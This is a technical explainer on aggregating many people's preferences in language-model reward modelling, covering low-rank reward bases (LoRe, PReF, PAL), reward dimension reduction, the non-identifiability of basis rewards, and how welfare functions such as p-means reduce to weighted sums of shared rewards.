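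Suppose a response is worth 1 to everyone in a population of one million except one person, who gets 0. A random panel of 380 has about a 0.04% chance of including that person. If it misses them, the minimum score in the panel is 1. Even if no one is drawn twice, the panel would need half a million members to have a 50% chance of including them. Random sampling can't avoid this problem, because a panel that misses the person gives the same scores as it would if everyone got 1.

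The geometric mean falls in between. If every utility is at least 0.01, its logarithm lies in a range about 4.6 wide, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average logarithm. The required panel grows with the square of the range, to about 8,000 people for an error of 0.1 in the logarithm. If utilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, this guarantee no longer holds either.

A developer could instead protect the worst-off group. With 20 known groups and 1,000 candidates, about 530 people from each group, or 10,600 in total, are enough to estimate every group's average, and therefore the lowest average, within 0.1. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population. However, someone has to choose the groups, and a group with a good average can contain people who are doing very badly.

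Small minorities can have a similar problem even under a weighted sum. A group with 0.1% of the total weight has about a 68% chance of having no members on a panel of 380. Leaving the group out causes only a small error in the weighted sum because its weight is small, but its members' preferences still go uncounted.

### Sixteen objectives reduced to four

Another response is to keep a trained dial but give it fewer entries. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) tried this on a simulated traffic light at a crossroads with 16 incoming lanes. Each lane has its own reward, which falls as its cars wait longer. The controller is a small neural network that chooses which traffic may go. Most benchmarks in this field have two to four objectives, so Park and Sung modified an existing simulator to get 16.

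They replace the 16 rewards with four weighted averages of them:

f(r) = A · r

Here r is the list of 16 rewards, and A is a table of positive numbers with four rows and 16 columns, where each row sums to one. While the controller is learning, a second network is trained to reconstruct the 16 rewards from the four averages, and training also adjusts A to reduce the reconstruction error. This is meant to keep as much information about the lanes as possible in the averages. An existing algorithm then trains one conditioned policy on weight vectors with four entries instead of 16.

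Park and Sung prove that if a policy is optimal for some weighting of the four averages, it is also Pareto-optimal for the original 16 rewards. They reason that if another policy were better for some lane and worse for none, all four averages would be higher under it, because each average gives every lane a positive weight. The first policy then couldn't have been optimal.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because about 989 of 1,000 candidates with 16 independent scores are on the Pareto front anyway. Many points on the original front may also be out of reach. For example, four people's scores could be combined into two averages, with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Changing the balance between the averages moves the first pair's combined weight between 0.2 and 0.8, but no setting can favour the first person over the second.

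Park and Sung compared their method with training on all 16 rewards and with three other ways of reducing the rewards to four. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the rewards vary most. Non-negative PCA restricts those directions to non-negative entries, and an autoencoder compresses the rewards with a neural network. Higher hypervolume is better, and so is lower sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions.

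| Method | Hypervolume (×10^61) | Sparsity (×10^5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 rewards | 4.4 | 1,842 |
| PCA | 0 | 3,837 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 7,834 |
| Non-negative PCA | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| Park and Sung | 166.9 | 2.3 |

PCA can give a lane a negative entry, which means a longer wait there raises one of the reduced rewards. When Park and Sung allowed negative entries in their own method, its hypervolume also fell to zero. The non-negative version of PCA avoids this, but its best runs produced four copies of a single average.

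The new method's hypervolume is 37.9 times that of training on all 16 rewards, or about 25% more per dimension. The ratio depends heavily on a cut-off, because hypervolume only counts outcomes above a chosen minimum for every lane. Park and Sung's main results set this minimum at −10,000. At −20,000 the ratio is 5.9, and at −40,000 it is 1.8. Averaged over 15,504 weightings of the 16 lanes, the best available policy scored −2,000 with the new method and −3,400 with all 16 rewards, but results varied a lot between runs. The reduction seems to help, though probably by much less than a factor of 38.

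A second test, on a simulated moon landing, reduced five objectives to three and increased hypervolume by a factor of 8.3.

A dial over stakeholders mainly lacks a way to translate the operator's chosen weights on the 16 lanes into a setting of the four averages. Often, no setting produces those weights. Park and Sung leave this translation to future work.

The traffic problem may also be unusually easy to compress. Two averages already achieved about 80% of the hypervolume of four, and ten did worse than two. The light has only four phases, and each lets several lanes move together, so many lanes gain and lose at the same time. Nothing similar links people's preferences about text, so a reduction to four rewards would work as well only if their tastes happened to overlap as much.

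## How can a few shared rewards describe many people?

People might care about the same few qualities in a response, such as detail and friendliness, and differ only in how much they care about each. The low-rank reward model assumes this. It writes person u's reward as a weighted sum of K reward functions that everyone shares:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1·b₁(x, y) + … + w_uK·b_K(x, y)

The functions b₁ to b_K are the basis rewards. The numbers w_u1 to w_uK are person u's basis weights, which are different from stakeholder weights.

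Suppose we score three responses for detail and friendliness. A is detailed but cold (3, 0), B is friendly but lacks detail (0, 3), and C has some of each (2, 2).

| Person (weights on detail, friendliness) | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (0.9, 0.1) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Ben (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Cleo (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

All three have different favourites, even though the model has only two basis rewards.

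### Filling in a table of people and responses

Bose and colleagues trace this model to collaborative ranking, a technique that uses many people's comparisons to predict how each of them would rank items they haven't compared. It starts from a table P with a row for each of N people and a column for each of M items. Each entry is one person's reward for one item. The low-rank assumption is that P is the product of two much thinner tables:

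P = W · R

W has K columns and holds everyone's basis weights, while R has K rows and holds every item's basis rewards. For a million people and a thousand responses, P has a billion entries, but with K = 8, W and R together have only about 8 million. Most of P is unknown because each person compares only a few pairs. But everyone's answers help estimate R, and once R is known, a few answers from one person are enough to estimate their row of W.

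With a language model, an item is a prompt and a response, and there are too many possible texts to give each one a column. Bose and colleagues therefore replace R with a function that computes K basis rewards for any text. In their experiments, a frozen reward model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and each basis reward is a weighted sum of those numbers.

### LoRe: learn the basis once, then fit each new person

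LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, has two stages. The first fits the basis rewards and the weights of all the training users together, by minimising

sum over people u of (1/n_u) · sum over u's comparisons of log(1 + exp(−[r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)]))

The logarithm is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the model gives the chosen response a much higher reward than the rejected one. Each person's weights must be nonnegative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues choose the K between 2 and 50 that works best on held-out data.

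The factor 1/n_u, where n_u is the number of comparisons person u made, gives everyone the same influence on the basis. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) instead pools all the comparisons, so someone who answers 200 questions has ten times the influence of someone who answers 20. This is a kind of stakeholder weight, applied before anyone sets weights at runtime.

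The second stage freezes the basis and fits only a new person's weights. Suppose someone prefers C to A and C to B in the example above. With weight w on detail and 1 − w on friendliness, A is worth 3w, B is worth 3(1 − w), and C is always worth 2. If both choices are free of error, w must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts it at 0.5. Two comparisons can narrow the estimate this much because w is the only unknown.

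Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the same two stages in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). Fitting the weights does not guarantee that they predict real people's choices, and Eldagla and colleagues report that a data-formatting bug affected LoRe's published accuracy.

Bose and colleagues suggest passing a person's basis weights to a model that already accepts objective weights. The model would then take K weights as input, one per basis reward, instead of one per person.

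### PReF: a better start and better questions

Fitting the basis and the weights together is harder than fitting either alone, because they are multiplied together and the optimisation can settle on a poor solution. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called PReF.

Shenfeld and colleagues put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, entering 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if not. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits the table into a sum of patterns, each made up of one score per person and one score per pair, and orders them by how much of the table they explain. The first K patterns provide starting values for the basis weights and the basis rewards. PReF refines both by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with a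 penalty on large weights. Results varied more between training runs when either the SVD or the penalty was left out.

This procedure needs several people to judge the same pairs, which is rare in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, people rated responses in their own conversations, so their judgements don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate users, and obtained 50 judgements per prompt. On this partly simulated data, with 40 answers per new user, using more than six basis rewards brought little improvement. The strength of the SVD patterns also levelled off at about six, which suggests a way to choose K with little computation.

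PReF also chooses which question to ask a new person next. Let d be the list of differences between two responses' basis rewards, and p the predicted chance that the person picks the first response. The method keeps a running total of what past questions have revealed,

H = β·I + sum over past questions of p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about a new question is then proportional to

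√(dᵀ · H⁻¹ · d)

Suppose β = 1, and the person has already answered four questions in which the responses differed by 1 in detail and not at all in friendliness. If the two possible answers to each question were equally likely, each question adds 0.25 to the entry for detail, so the four raise it from 1 to 2. The entry for friendliness stays at 1. Another question about detail has an uncertainty of √(1/2), or about 0.71, and a question about friendliness has an uncertainty of 1, so the next question should be about friendliness. PReF can generate two responses that differ in the most uncertain direction, so it doesn't need to find such a question in a list. In the tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

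### Should weights be allowed to go negative?

PReF allows negative basis weights, and LoRe doesn't. This matters most when K is small. Suppose one person likes long answers, another likes short ones, and the only basis reward is length. LoRe's weights lie on the simplex, so a single weight has to equal 1 and both people get the same reward function. PReF can give one person a weight of +1 and the other −1.

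Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated people with known tastes. Their method uses signed weights and splits them into a set that everyone shares and a personal deviation from it. With one basis reward, their method predicted 89.0% of held-out choices, while LoRe predicted 50.9%, no better than chance. With two, LoRe reached 88.8%. It can then learn a reward and its opposite, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 equal 0.8 times the first reward.

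More generally, one extra basis reward is enough to make up for the lack of negative weights. In a model with K signed weights, each person is a point in K-dimensional space, and any finite set of points fits inside a large enough simplex, whose K + 1 corners are the basis rewards. So unless K is very small, the choice between LoRe's weights and PReF's has little effect on which training users a model can describe.

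A simplex model can only mix its basis rewards, so it cannot represent a new user whose preferences are more extreme than those rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in *PAL*, which uses simplex weights. Signed weights avoid it, but a few noisy answers can then produce extreme values, which is one reason for PReF's penalty.

The signs of the weights also matter for the model that receives them, because the conditioned policies tested so far, such as MAESTRO and LambdaMix, are designed for nonnegative weights that sum to one. To use signed weights, a developer could add the negative of each basis reward as a further objective, which doubles the number of weights. Another option, which works with any weights, is to generate several candidate responses and pick the one with the highest weighted reward, as Shenfeld and colleagues did in one of their tests.

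### Ideal points

If length is a basis reward in a weighted sum and someone's weight on it is positive, the model predicts that they will always prefer a longer response, other things being equal. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead represents responses and people as points in the same space, and a response scores higher the closer it is to the person's ideal point. Each ideal point is a mixture of K shared prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

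This is less different from the low-rank model than it looks. If z is the response's position and a is the person's ideal point, the reward is

−‖z − a‖² = −‖z‖² + 2·z·a − ‖a‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. The first term is the same for every person. Only the middle term depends on both, and it is a weighted sum over the prototypes because a is itself a weighted sum of them. This kind of ideal-point model is therefore a low-rank model plus one extra reward to which everyone gives the same weight. For example, two basis rewards, length and length squared, are enough to give every person their own ideal length.

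The equivalence holds when the map from embeddings to positions is linear, which is the case Chen and colleagues analyse mathematically. In their experiments, a small neural network does the mapping, so the rewards in the distance version are no longer linear in the person's weights. This makes the model more flexible, but it loses the guarantee, convenient for shared decisions, that any weighted sum of people's rewards is also a weighted sum of the basis rewards. Chen and colleagues also offer a version without distances, which Bose and colleagues identify as a special case of their own model.

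Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give each person a reward model with its own low-rank adapter, and the adapters share a component. This avoids assuming that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few functions, but it leaves no short list of weights to adjust.

### A point or a distribution

All these methods produce a single best guess of a person's weights, even if the person has answered only three questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each person as a probability distribution over possible weights.

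In their method, variational reward factorisation, a neural network called an encoder turns each of the person's comparisons into its own Gaussian (a bell curve) over positions in a preference space. The method then multiplies these Gaussians, so the more certain ones count for more. For example, if one Gaussian is centred at position 0 with variance 1 and another at position 3 with variance 0.5, the combined estimate is position 2 with variance 1/3. Each of the K basis rewards has its own Gaussian in the same space. A person's weight on a basis reward depends on how close the two Gaussians are in position and spread, and a final step makes the weights sum to one.

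The training loss also discounts predictions on which a person's basis rewards disagree. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two basis rewards, and one scores the first response higher by 2 while the other scores the second higher by 1. The weighted difference is 0.5, so the ordinary formula gives the first response a 62% chance of being preferred. The discounted version gives it 59%.

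Neither measure of uncertainty exactly tracks how uncertain we are about a person's weights. Multiplying Gaussians always reduces the variance, even if the comparisons contradict each other. Two comparisons that point to 0 and 3 give the same combined variance as two that both point to 3, as long as the individual variances are the same. The discount would apply equally to someone whose weights we knew for certain were split evenly between two basis rewards. An operator should probably check both figures against held-out answers before using them to judge how far to trust a person's weights.

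The encoder's clearer advantage is speed. It computes a new person's weights in one pass, which takes 0.6 milliseconds, while LoRe, PReF and PAL run an optimisation that takes 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million people, Lee, Kweon and colleagues put the time at under 10 minutes for the encoder and more than 30 hours for PReF. These times exclude running the language model on everyone's comparisons, and the slower calculations are easy to spread over many machines.

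| Method | Basis weights | How it scores a response | How it finds a new person's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Simplex | Weighted sum | Optimisation |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | Any sign | Weighted sum | Optimisation, with chosen questions |
| PAL, Chen and colleagues | Simplex | Distance to an ideal point, or weighted sum | Optimisation |
| Variational reward factorisation, Lee, Kweon and colleagues | Simplex | Weighted sum | One pass of an encoder |
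| Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues | Any sign, with a shared part | Weighted sum | Optimisation |

### Why a single basis reward may have no fixed meaning

A control panel with K sliders, each labeled with its basis reward, doesn't work when the weights are unconstrained.

Suppose one model has learned detail and friendliness as its basis rewards, and Ana's weights on them are 3 and 1. A second model has learned two different basis rewards, detail plus friendliness and detail minus friendliness. If Ana's weights in the second model are 2 and 1, her reward is

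2·(detail + friendliness) + 1·(detail − friendliness) = 3·detail + 1·friendliness

This is the same reward as before. Everyone else's weights convert in the same way, so the two models make identical predictions and comparison data cannot distinguish them. But raising the first slider's weight by 1 rewards extra detail in the first model, and both detail and friendliness in the second.

The same is true of any invertible K-by-K matrix Q. If w is the row of a person's weights and b is the column of basis rewards, then

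w · b = (w · Q⁻¹) · (Q · b)

so we can replace the basis rewards with Q · b and adjust everyone's weights to compensate. When K = 1, this includes reversing the sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a 2026 paper on learning from several experts, makes this point about a single shared reward: reversing the reward and every expert's weight leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. After retraining, a slider labelled "longer" could therefore make answers shorter.

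PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't determine a unique basis, because rotating the basis leaves the size of the weights unchanged. Simplex weights rule out some bases but still allow many. For example, we can replace two basis rewards with more extreme versions, 1.5·b₁ − 0.5·b₂ and 1.5·b₂ − 0.5·b₁. Someone who had 100% of their weight on b₁ now has 75% on the first new reward and 25% on the second, and the model's predictions about them don't change.

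Factor analysis has a similar problem, called rotational ambiguity. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) describes several algorithms that pick one version of the factors after fitting. Eldagla and colleagues recommend a fix of this type. They find the directions in which people's deviations vary most, then rotate them with varimax, a standard procedure that makes them easier to interpret. This gives definite axes for a given population, but the axes can change direction when new people join.

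The axes also need names. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each axis and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These resembled the traits they had built into their simulated users, but real data have no known traits to check the labels against. Eldagla and colleagues instead started with named qualities. They had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, and used the average difference between the texts' embeddings as the direction for that quality. When two models wrote the texts from identical prompts, the directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. For "repetition" the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other.

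The data can determine each person's whole reward function, except for the constants that comparisons never reveal. The shared part in the method of Eldagla and colleagues also does not depend on the choice of basis. A slider that moves from one group's reward function to another's would therefore keep its meaning after a change of basis, as long as the developer converts its end points too.

Even these functions are easier to recognise by their scores than by their coordinates. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part separately on two halves of a population. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores for pairs of responses correlated at 0.92.

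### How many numbers, and how many answers?

LoRe needs 4,096 parameters for each basis reward and K weights for each person. With K = 8 and a million people, that makes

8 × 4,096 + 8 × 1,000,000 = 8,032,768

At two bytes each, these numbers take up about 16 megabytes. A separate set of 4,096 parameters for each person would total 4.1 billion parameters. A basis of eight rewards is realistic. Lee, Kweon and colleagues used eight on PRISM, and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared methods using eight basis rewards for LoRe and sixteen for PReF.

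Storage is therefore not the problem at this scale. Getting enough answers from each person is harder, and a small K helps here too. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for PAL with a linear map. For N people who each answer m comparisons, and embeddings with D dimensions, the excess error on new comparisons is at most of order

√[(D² + K·D + K·N) / (N·m)]

ignoring constants and logarithms. Once N is much larger than D², this is roughly √(K/m). The number of answers each person must give then grows in proportion to K, so doubling the number of basis rewards doubles it. An earlier analysis without prototypes required a number proportional to D.

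However, "much larger than D²" is a demanding condition, because D² is about 17 million with 4,096 dimensions. For a million people and K = 8, the expression is √(24.8/m) instead of √(8/m), so each person would have to answer about three times as many questions as in the ideal case. That is still far fewer than if the number of questions had to be proportional to 4,096.

For someone who wasn't in the training data, the bound is the sum of two terms:

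√[(D² + D·K²) / N] + √(K/m)

The second term shrinks as the new person answers more questions. The first term reflects errors in the shared basis, and only more training users can reduce it. For the same million people, the first term is about 4, but the loss in the theorem can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. These results are more useful for showing how the requirements scale than for deciding how many questions to ask.

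Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the number of people. In their bound, some error remains unless the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each one provides. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a separately drawn rater. But one comparison per rater isn't enough to learn a basis, because even with millions of raters, the data show only what share of people prefers each response. A population in which everyone is undecided would look the same as one split into two opposing camps. To tell them apart, we need at least two answers from the same person.

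The training users also have to differ in the ways that affect which response is best. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies a system that repeatedly answers users, observes their choices and refits a low-rank model. Its regret is the total reward users lose when the model's top-ranked response isn't their best one. Kang proves that regret stays bounded if the users' weight vectors cover every direction of the basis that could change someone's best response. If they don't, regret can grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods. The proof assumes that each person's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin, which seems doubtful for text because a response can always be slightly reworded.

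If none of the training users cares whether an answer is easy to follow when read aloud, their comparisons contain no information about that quality, so the basis is unlikely to include it. A blind user who joins later then can't express that preference through the K weights, however many questions they answer.

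## How do weights on people become weights on shared rewards?

If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same K basis rewards, then so is any weighted sum of people's rewards. Let s_u be person u's stakeholder weight, where the N weights sum to one. Collecting the terms for each basis reward gives

s₁r₁ + … + s_N·r_N = W₁b₁ + … + W_K·b_K

W_k = s₁w_1k + … + s_N·w_Nk

Each W_k is the weighted average of people's basis weights on reward k. The two sides of the first line are the same reward function, so they have the same best policy for any KL penalty.

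Suppose there are four people and two basis rewards. If the stakeholder weights are equal, each is 0.25. Doubling the last person's weight relative to the others changes the weights to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Person | Basis weights | Equal weights | Last person doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
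| **Setting W** | | **(0.525, 0.475)** | **(0.42, 0.58)** |

Bose and colleagues suggest giving one person's basis weights to a model that accepts objective weights. W can be given to the same model instead. Computing W for a million people and K = 8 takes about 8 million multiplications each time the stakeholder weights change, and adds no work when the model answers.

Weights on people translate exactly into weights on the K basis rewards, because those rewards determine everyone's reward. Park and Sung had no such translation from weights on 16 traffic lanes to a setting of four averages, because four averages don't determine the values for all 16 lanes.

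The reduction also helps when a minority bloc gets extra weight. Training on random weights for 100 people would almost never include a case where ten of them hold a quarter of the total weight. But the reduction turns that case into a single set of K weights on the shared rewards, and training across such sets has probably included one close to it.

Many stakeholder weightings produce the same weights on the shared rewards. Giving 0.525 to the first person, 0.475 to the last and nothing to the other two also produces (0.525, 0.475), so the model behaves exactly as it does when all four people count equally. With a million people and eight basis rewards on the simplex, there are at least 999,992 independent ways to change the stakeholder weights without changing W.

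You can't tell from the setting alone whose preferences count. This matters when people's tastes change. If the second person's basis weights move to (0.4, 0.6), equal weighting lowers the first entry of W to 0.425, while the weighting that ignores this person leaves W unchanged. An operator should therefore store the stakeholder weights and recompute W from them.

Unlike sliders on individual basis rewards, weights on people also keep their meaning when retraining changes the basis. If a new basis multiplies everyone's basis weights by the same matrix, W is multiplied by that matrix too, and the combined reward stays the same. In the method of Eldagla and colleagues, the shared part of people's weights enters W unchanged, so stakeholder weights affect only the average personal deviation.

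### What the average leaves out

To maximise average utility, a developer needs to know only W about the population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to estimate W, up to scale, if everyone's preference vector has the same length.

One way to see why is to ask each person to choose between two responses whose features differ in a random direction q, and to record q if they choose the first and −q if they choose the second. By symmetry, a person's average record over all possible questions points along their preference vector. If all the preference vectors have the same length, averaging the records over people gives a multiple of the average preference vector. Assuming equal lengths amounts to a value judgement that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

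Without such a rule, the size of a person's rewards acts as an extra weight on that person. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives an example with three agents who have 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 of the influence. The first assigns a reward of 6 to one response, and the other two each assign a reward of 1 to a second response. The weighted sum favours the first response by 1.5 to 0.75, although agents with three quarters of the influence prefer the second. A rule in the same paper that uses only comparison probabilities picks the second response.

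The average also doesn't measure disagreement. Suppose the four people in the table choose between a response with basis rewards (3, 0) and one with (1.5, 1.5). The first is worth 3, 2.4, 0.9 and 0 to them, an average of 1.575 with a standard deviation of about 1.19. The second is worth 1.5 to everyone. The first has the higher average, but subtracting just 0.1 standard deviations lowers its score to about 1.46, so the second ranks higher.

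Four identical people with basis weights (0.525, 0.475) would have the same W, but all of them would prefer the first response. To tell the two populations apart, we need the variances and covariances of people's basis weights. For K = 8, that adds 36 numbers to the eight averages, however many people there are. Ge and colleagues prove that these numbers can be identified from two ordinary comparisons per person, but not from one.

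### Giving the worst-off more weight

The p-means are not weighted sums, so the rearrangement doesn't apply to them directly. Let U_u be person u's expected reward under a policy π, and let f be an increasing, concave welfare function, such as a p-mean with p ≤ 1. The developer wants to maximise

f(U₁, …, U_N) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective has a single peak, which we can call π*. Each U_u is linear in the policy's probabilities, so f is concave in them, and the KL penalty is strictly convex. At the peak, no small move towards another policy can improve the objective. For a small move, the change in f is approximately

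g₁·(change in U₁) + … + g_N·(change in U_N)

where g_u is the partial derivative of f with respect to U_u at π*. Now hold these derivatives fixed and use them as stakeholder weights in an ordinary weighted sum:

g₁U₁ + … + g_N·U_N − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At π*, this objective has the same slope in every direction as the original one. Because it is also concave, π* maximises it too. The policy that maximises welfare therefore also maximises a weighted sum of people's rewards, so the reduction to K numbers applies again, with g_u in place of s_u.

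For a p-mean, the weights are

g_u = (1/N) · (M_p / U_u)^(1−p)

If three people have expected rewards of 1, 4 and 4, the first person has four times the weight of each of the others at p = 0, and 16 times at p = −1. The minimum has no derivative when several people tie for the lowest expected reward, but some set of weights on those people still works.

These weights needn't sum to one. In the example with p = 0 they are 0.84, 0.21 and 0.21, which sum to 1.26. Rescaling them to sum to one requires dividing β by 1.26 too, but a conditioned policy trained at a single β has no input for changing β. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids this problem by subtracting the KL penalty from each utility before applying the welfare function, so the scale cancels.

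All of this is standard convex analysis. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) proves the related result that, with two utilities and a convex set of policies, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the same derivatives as weights when they train a policy. They also point out that the objective generally isn't concave in the policy's parameters, even if f is concave. So for a neural network, the argument only shows that a point where training on f could stop is also a point where training on the weighted sum could stop, and that point may not be the best policy for either.

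### A mixture that no fixed weights can select

Suppose two people want response A and one wants B, and everyone gets a reward of 1 for their preferred response and 0 for the other. If the policy gives A with probability q, the expected rewards are q, q and 1 − q. Without a KL penalty, setting the derivative of the p-mean to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = 2^(1/(1−p))

The best share of A is 80% at p = 0.5, two thirds at p = 0 and about 59% at p = −1. It approaches one half as p goes to minus infinity.

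At each of these optima, the gradient weights are proportional to 1, 1 and 2, so the two people who want A together have half the total weight and the person who wants B has the other half. A and B therefore get the same weighted score, and every value of q maximizes the weighted sum. This means a linear dial can't select the mixture, and a slight change in the weights makes it always select A or always select B.

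*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. For any fixed reward function, at least one optimal policy has no randomness, so no reward function can make a mixture the only optimal policy.

A KL penalty removes the tie. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the best policy at p = 0 produces A about 64% of the time. This policy is the unique optimum of a weighted sum that gives the first two people a combined weight of 0.528 and the third a weight of 0.472, with β rescaled to 0.096.

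With a small β, however, a slight change in the combined weights can change the policy's responses a lot. Moving the weights from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49) raises the share of A from 50% to 55% if β = 0.1, but to 88% if β = 0.01. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that a policy with a small KL penalty concentrates on the best responses for one weighting, so it does worse under other weightings unless they have the same best responses.

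The mixture also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each person's scale. If we add 1 to everyone's rewards, the best policy at p = 0 without a KL penalty always gives A. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a constant to keep all the utilities positive, and acknowledges that a different constant can change the policy.

It's debatable whether a shared decision should ever require a mixture. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes, among other things, that society's preferences over lotteries obey the same expected-utility axioms as an individual's. Under those axioms, a lottery can't be better than all of its possible outcomes. But a p-mean of expected utilities with p below 1 can rank a lottery between A and B above both. Someone who prefers the lottery to both outcomes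 because it's fairer has to reject the axioms for society.

### Finding the weights by iteration

The gradient weights depend on people's utilities under the best policy, which we don't know until we have found that policy. The obvious approach is to start with equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and average each of the K basis rewards.
2. Compute everyone's expected reward as the weighted sum of these K averages.
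3. Compute the gradient weights and combine them into W.
4. Find the best policy for W.

With a conditioned policy, the last step only requires changing the input. Step 1 estimates K numbers instead of N, so adding people only requires more arithmetic.

But with simple repetition, the policy can swing between extremes. In the A and B example with p = 0 and β = 0.1, equal weights produce a policy that gives A 97% of the time. The third person's utility is then so low that their share of the weight jumps to 0.93, and the next policy almost always gives B.

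Zahavy and colleagues avoid this by computing the weights from the average of all policies so far. Without a KL penalty, the first policy gives A, and the third person, whose utility is zero, gets all the weight in the next round, so the second policy gives B. The average is now half A, which leads to A again in the third round. After three rounds, A has the correct share of two thirds.

An operator would deploy the average by picking one of the stored policies at random for each response. With a conditioned policy, the operator would pick a stored setting at random instead, which can produce a mixture that no single setting can produce.

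Another option is to take small steps. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the welfare function with an approximation that has the same gradient at the current policy, and limits how far the new policy can move from the current one. The method takes one step, but repeating the step also works. If we start at 50% A and at each step apply a KL penalty with β = 1 for moving away from the previous policy, the share of A rises to 58%, 63% and then 65%, and approaches two thirds.

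Xiong and Singh come closest to the whole procedure. Their target set contains every reward vector whose p-mean is at least a chosen level. In each round, they find the shortest path from the current expected rewards to this set and use the path's direction as the weights for the next weighted-sum problem. This direction is proportional to the welfare gradient at the point where the path meets the set. Their framework also covers groups that weight shared objectives differently. The direction still has one entry per objective, regardless of the number of groups.

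The experiments on Llama-2-7B ran for seven rounds, estimated expected rewards from 100 samples, and solved each weighted-sum problem by combining the predictions of separately trained experts. With p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method's final distance from the target set was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for the same experts with fixed weights. For harmlessness and humour, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.720 and 0.723. The test favours the method, which is designed to minimise this distance.

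Xiong and Singh also prove that their main algorithm converges. However, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such guarantees assume an exact solution in every round, which training a neural network doesn't provide.

Noise in the estimated utilities biases the weights. At p = 0, a person's weight is proportional to 1/U_u. If someone's true utility is 0.2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, their weight is a third too high on average. For someone with a true utility of 0.8 and errors of the same size, it is less than 2% too high. Noise therefore tends to give badly-off people even more weight than they would get from their true utilities.

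Ganesh and Aggarwal show that, because of this bias, earlier methods need on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an error of ε, instead of 1/ε². They remove this increase by estimating the weights differently, and prove that plain averages are enough when the welfare function is sufficiently smooth. The p-means are smooth as long as everyone's utility stays well above zero.

### When welfare comes before averaging

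The gradient argument holds only if the developer computes welfare from expected utilities, as f(U₁, …, U_N). It fails if the developer applies f to the utilities of each response and then averages the results, as Park and colleagues do with their exponential family.

Suppose two people have basis weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three responses have basis rewards (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.4). The geometric means of the two people's rewards are 2, 2 and 2.4, so the rule that scores each response separately picks the third. No setting of W picks it, because the third response always scores 2.4 and one of the first two always scores at least 2.5. If the policy can randomise, maximising the welfare of expected utilities also rules out the third response, since a coin flip between the other two gives each person 2.5 on average.

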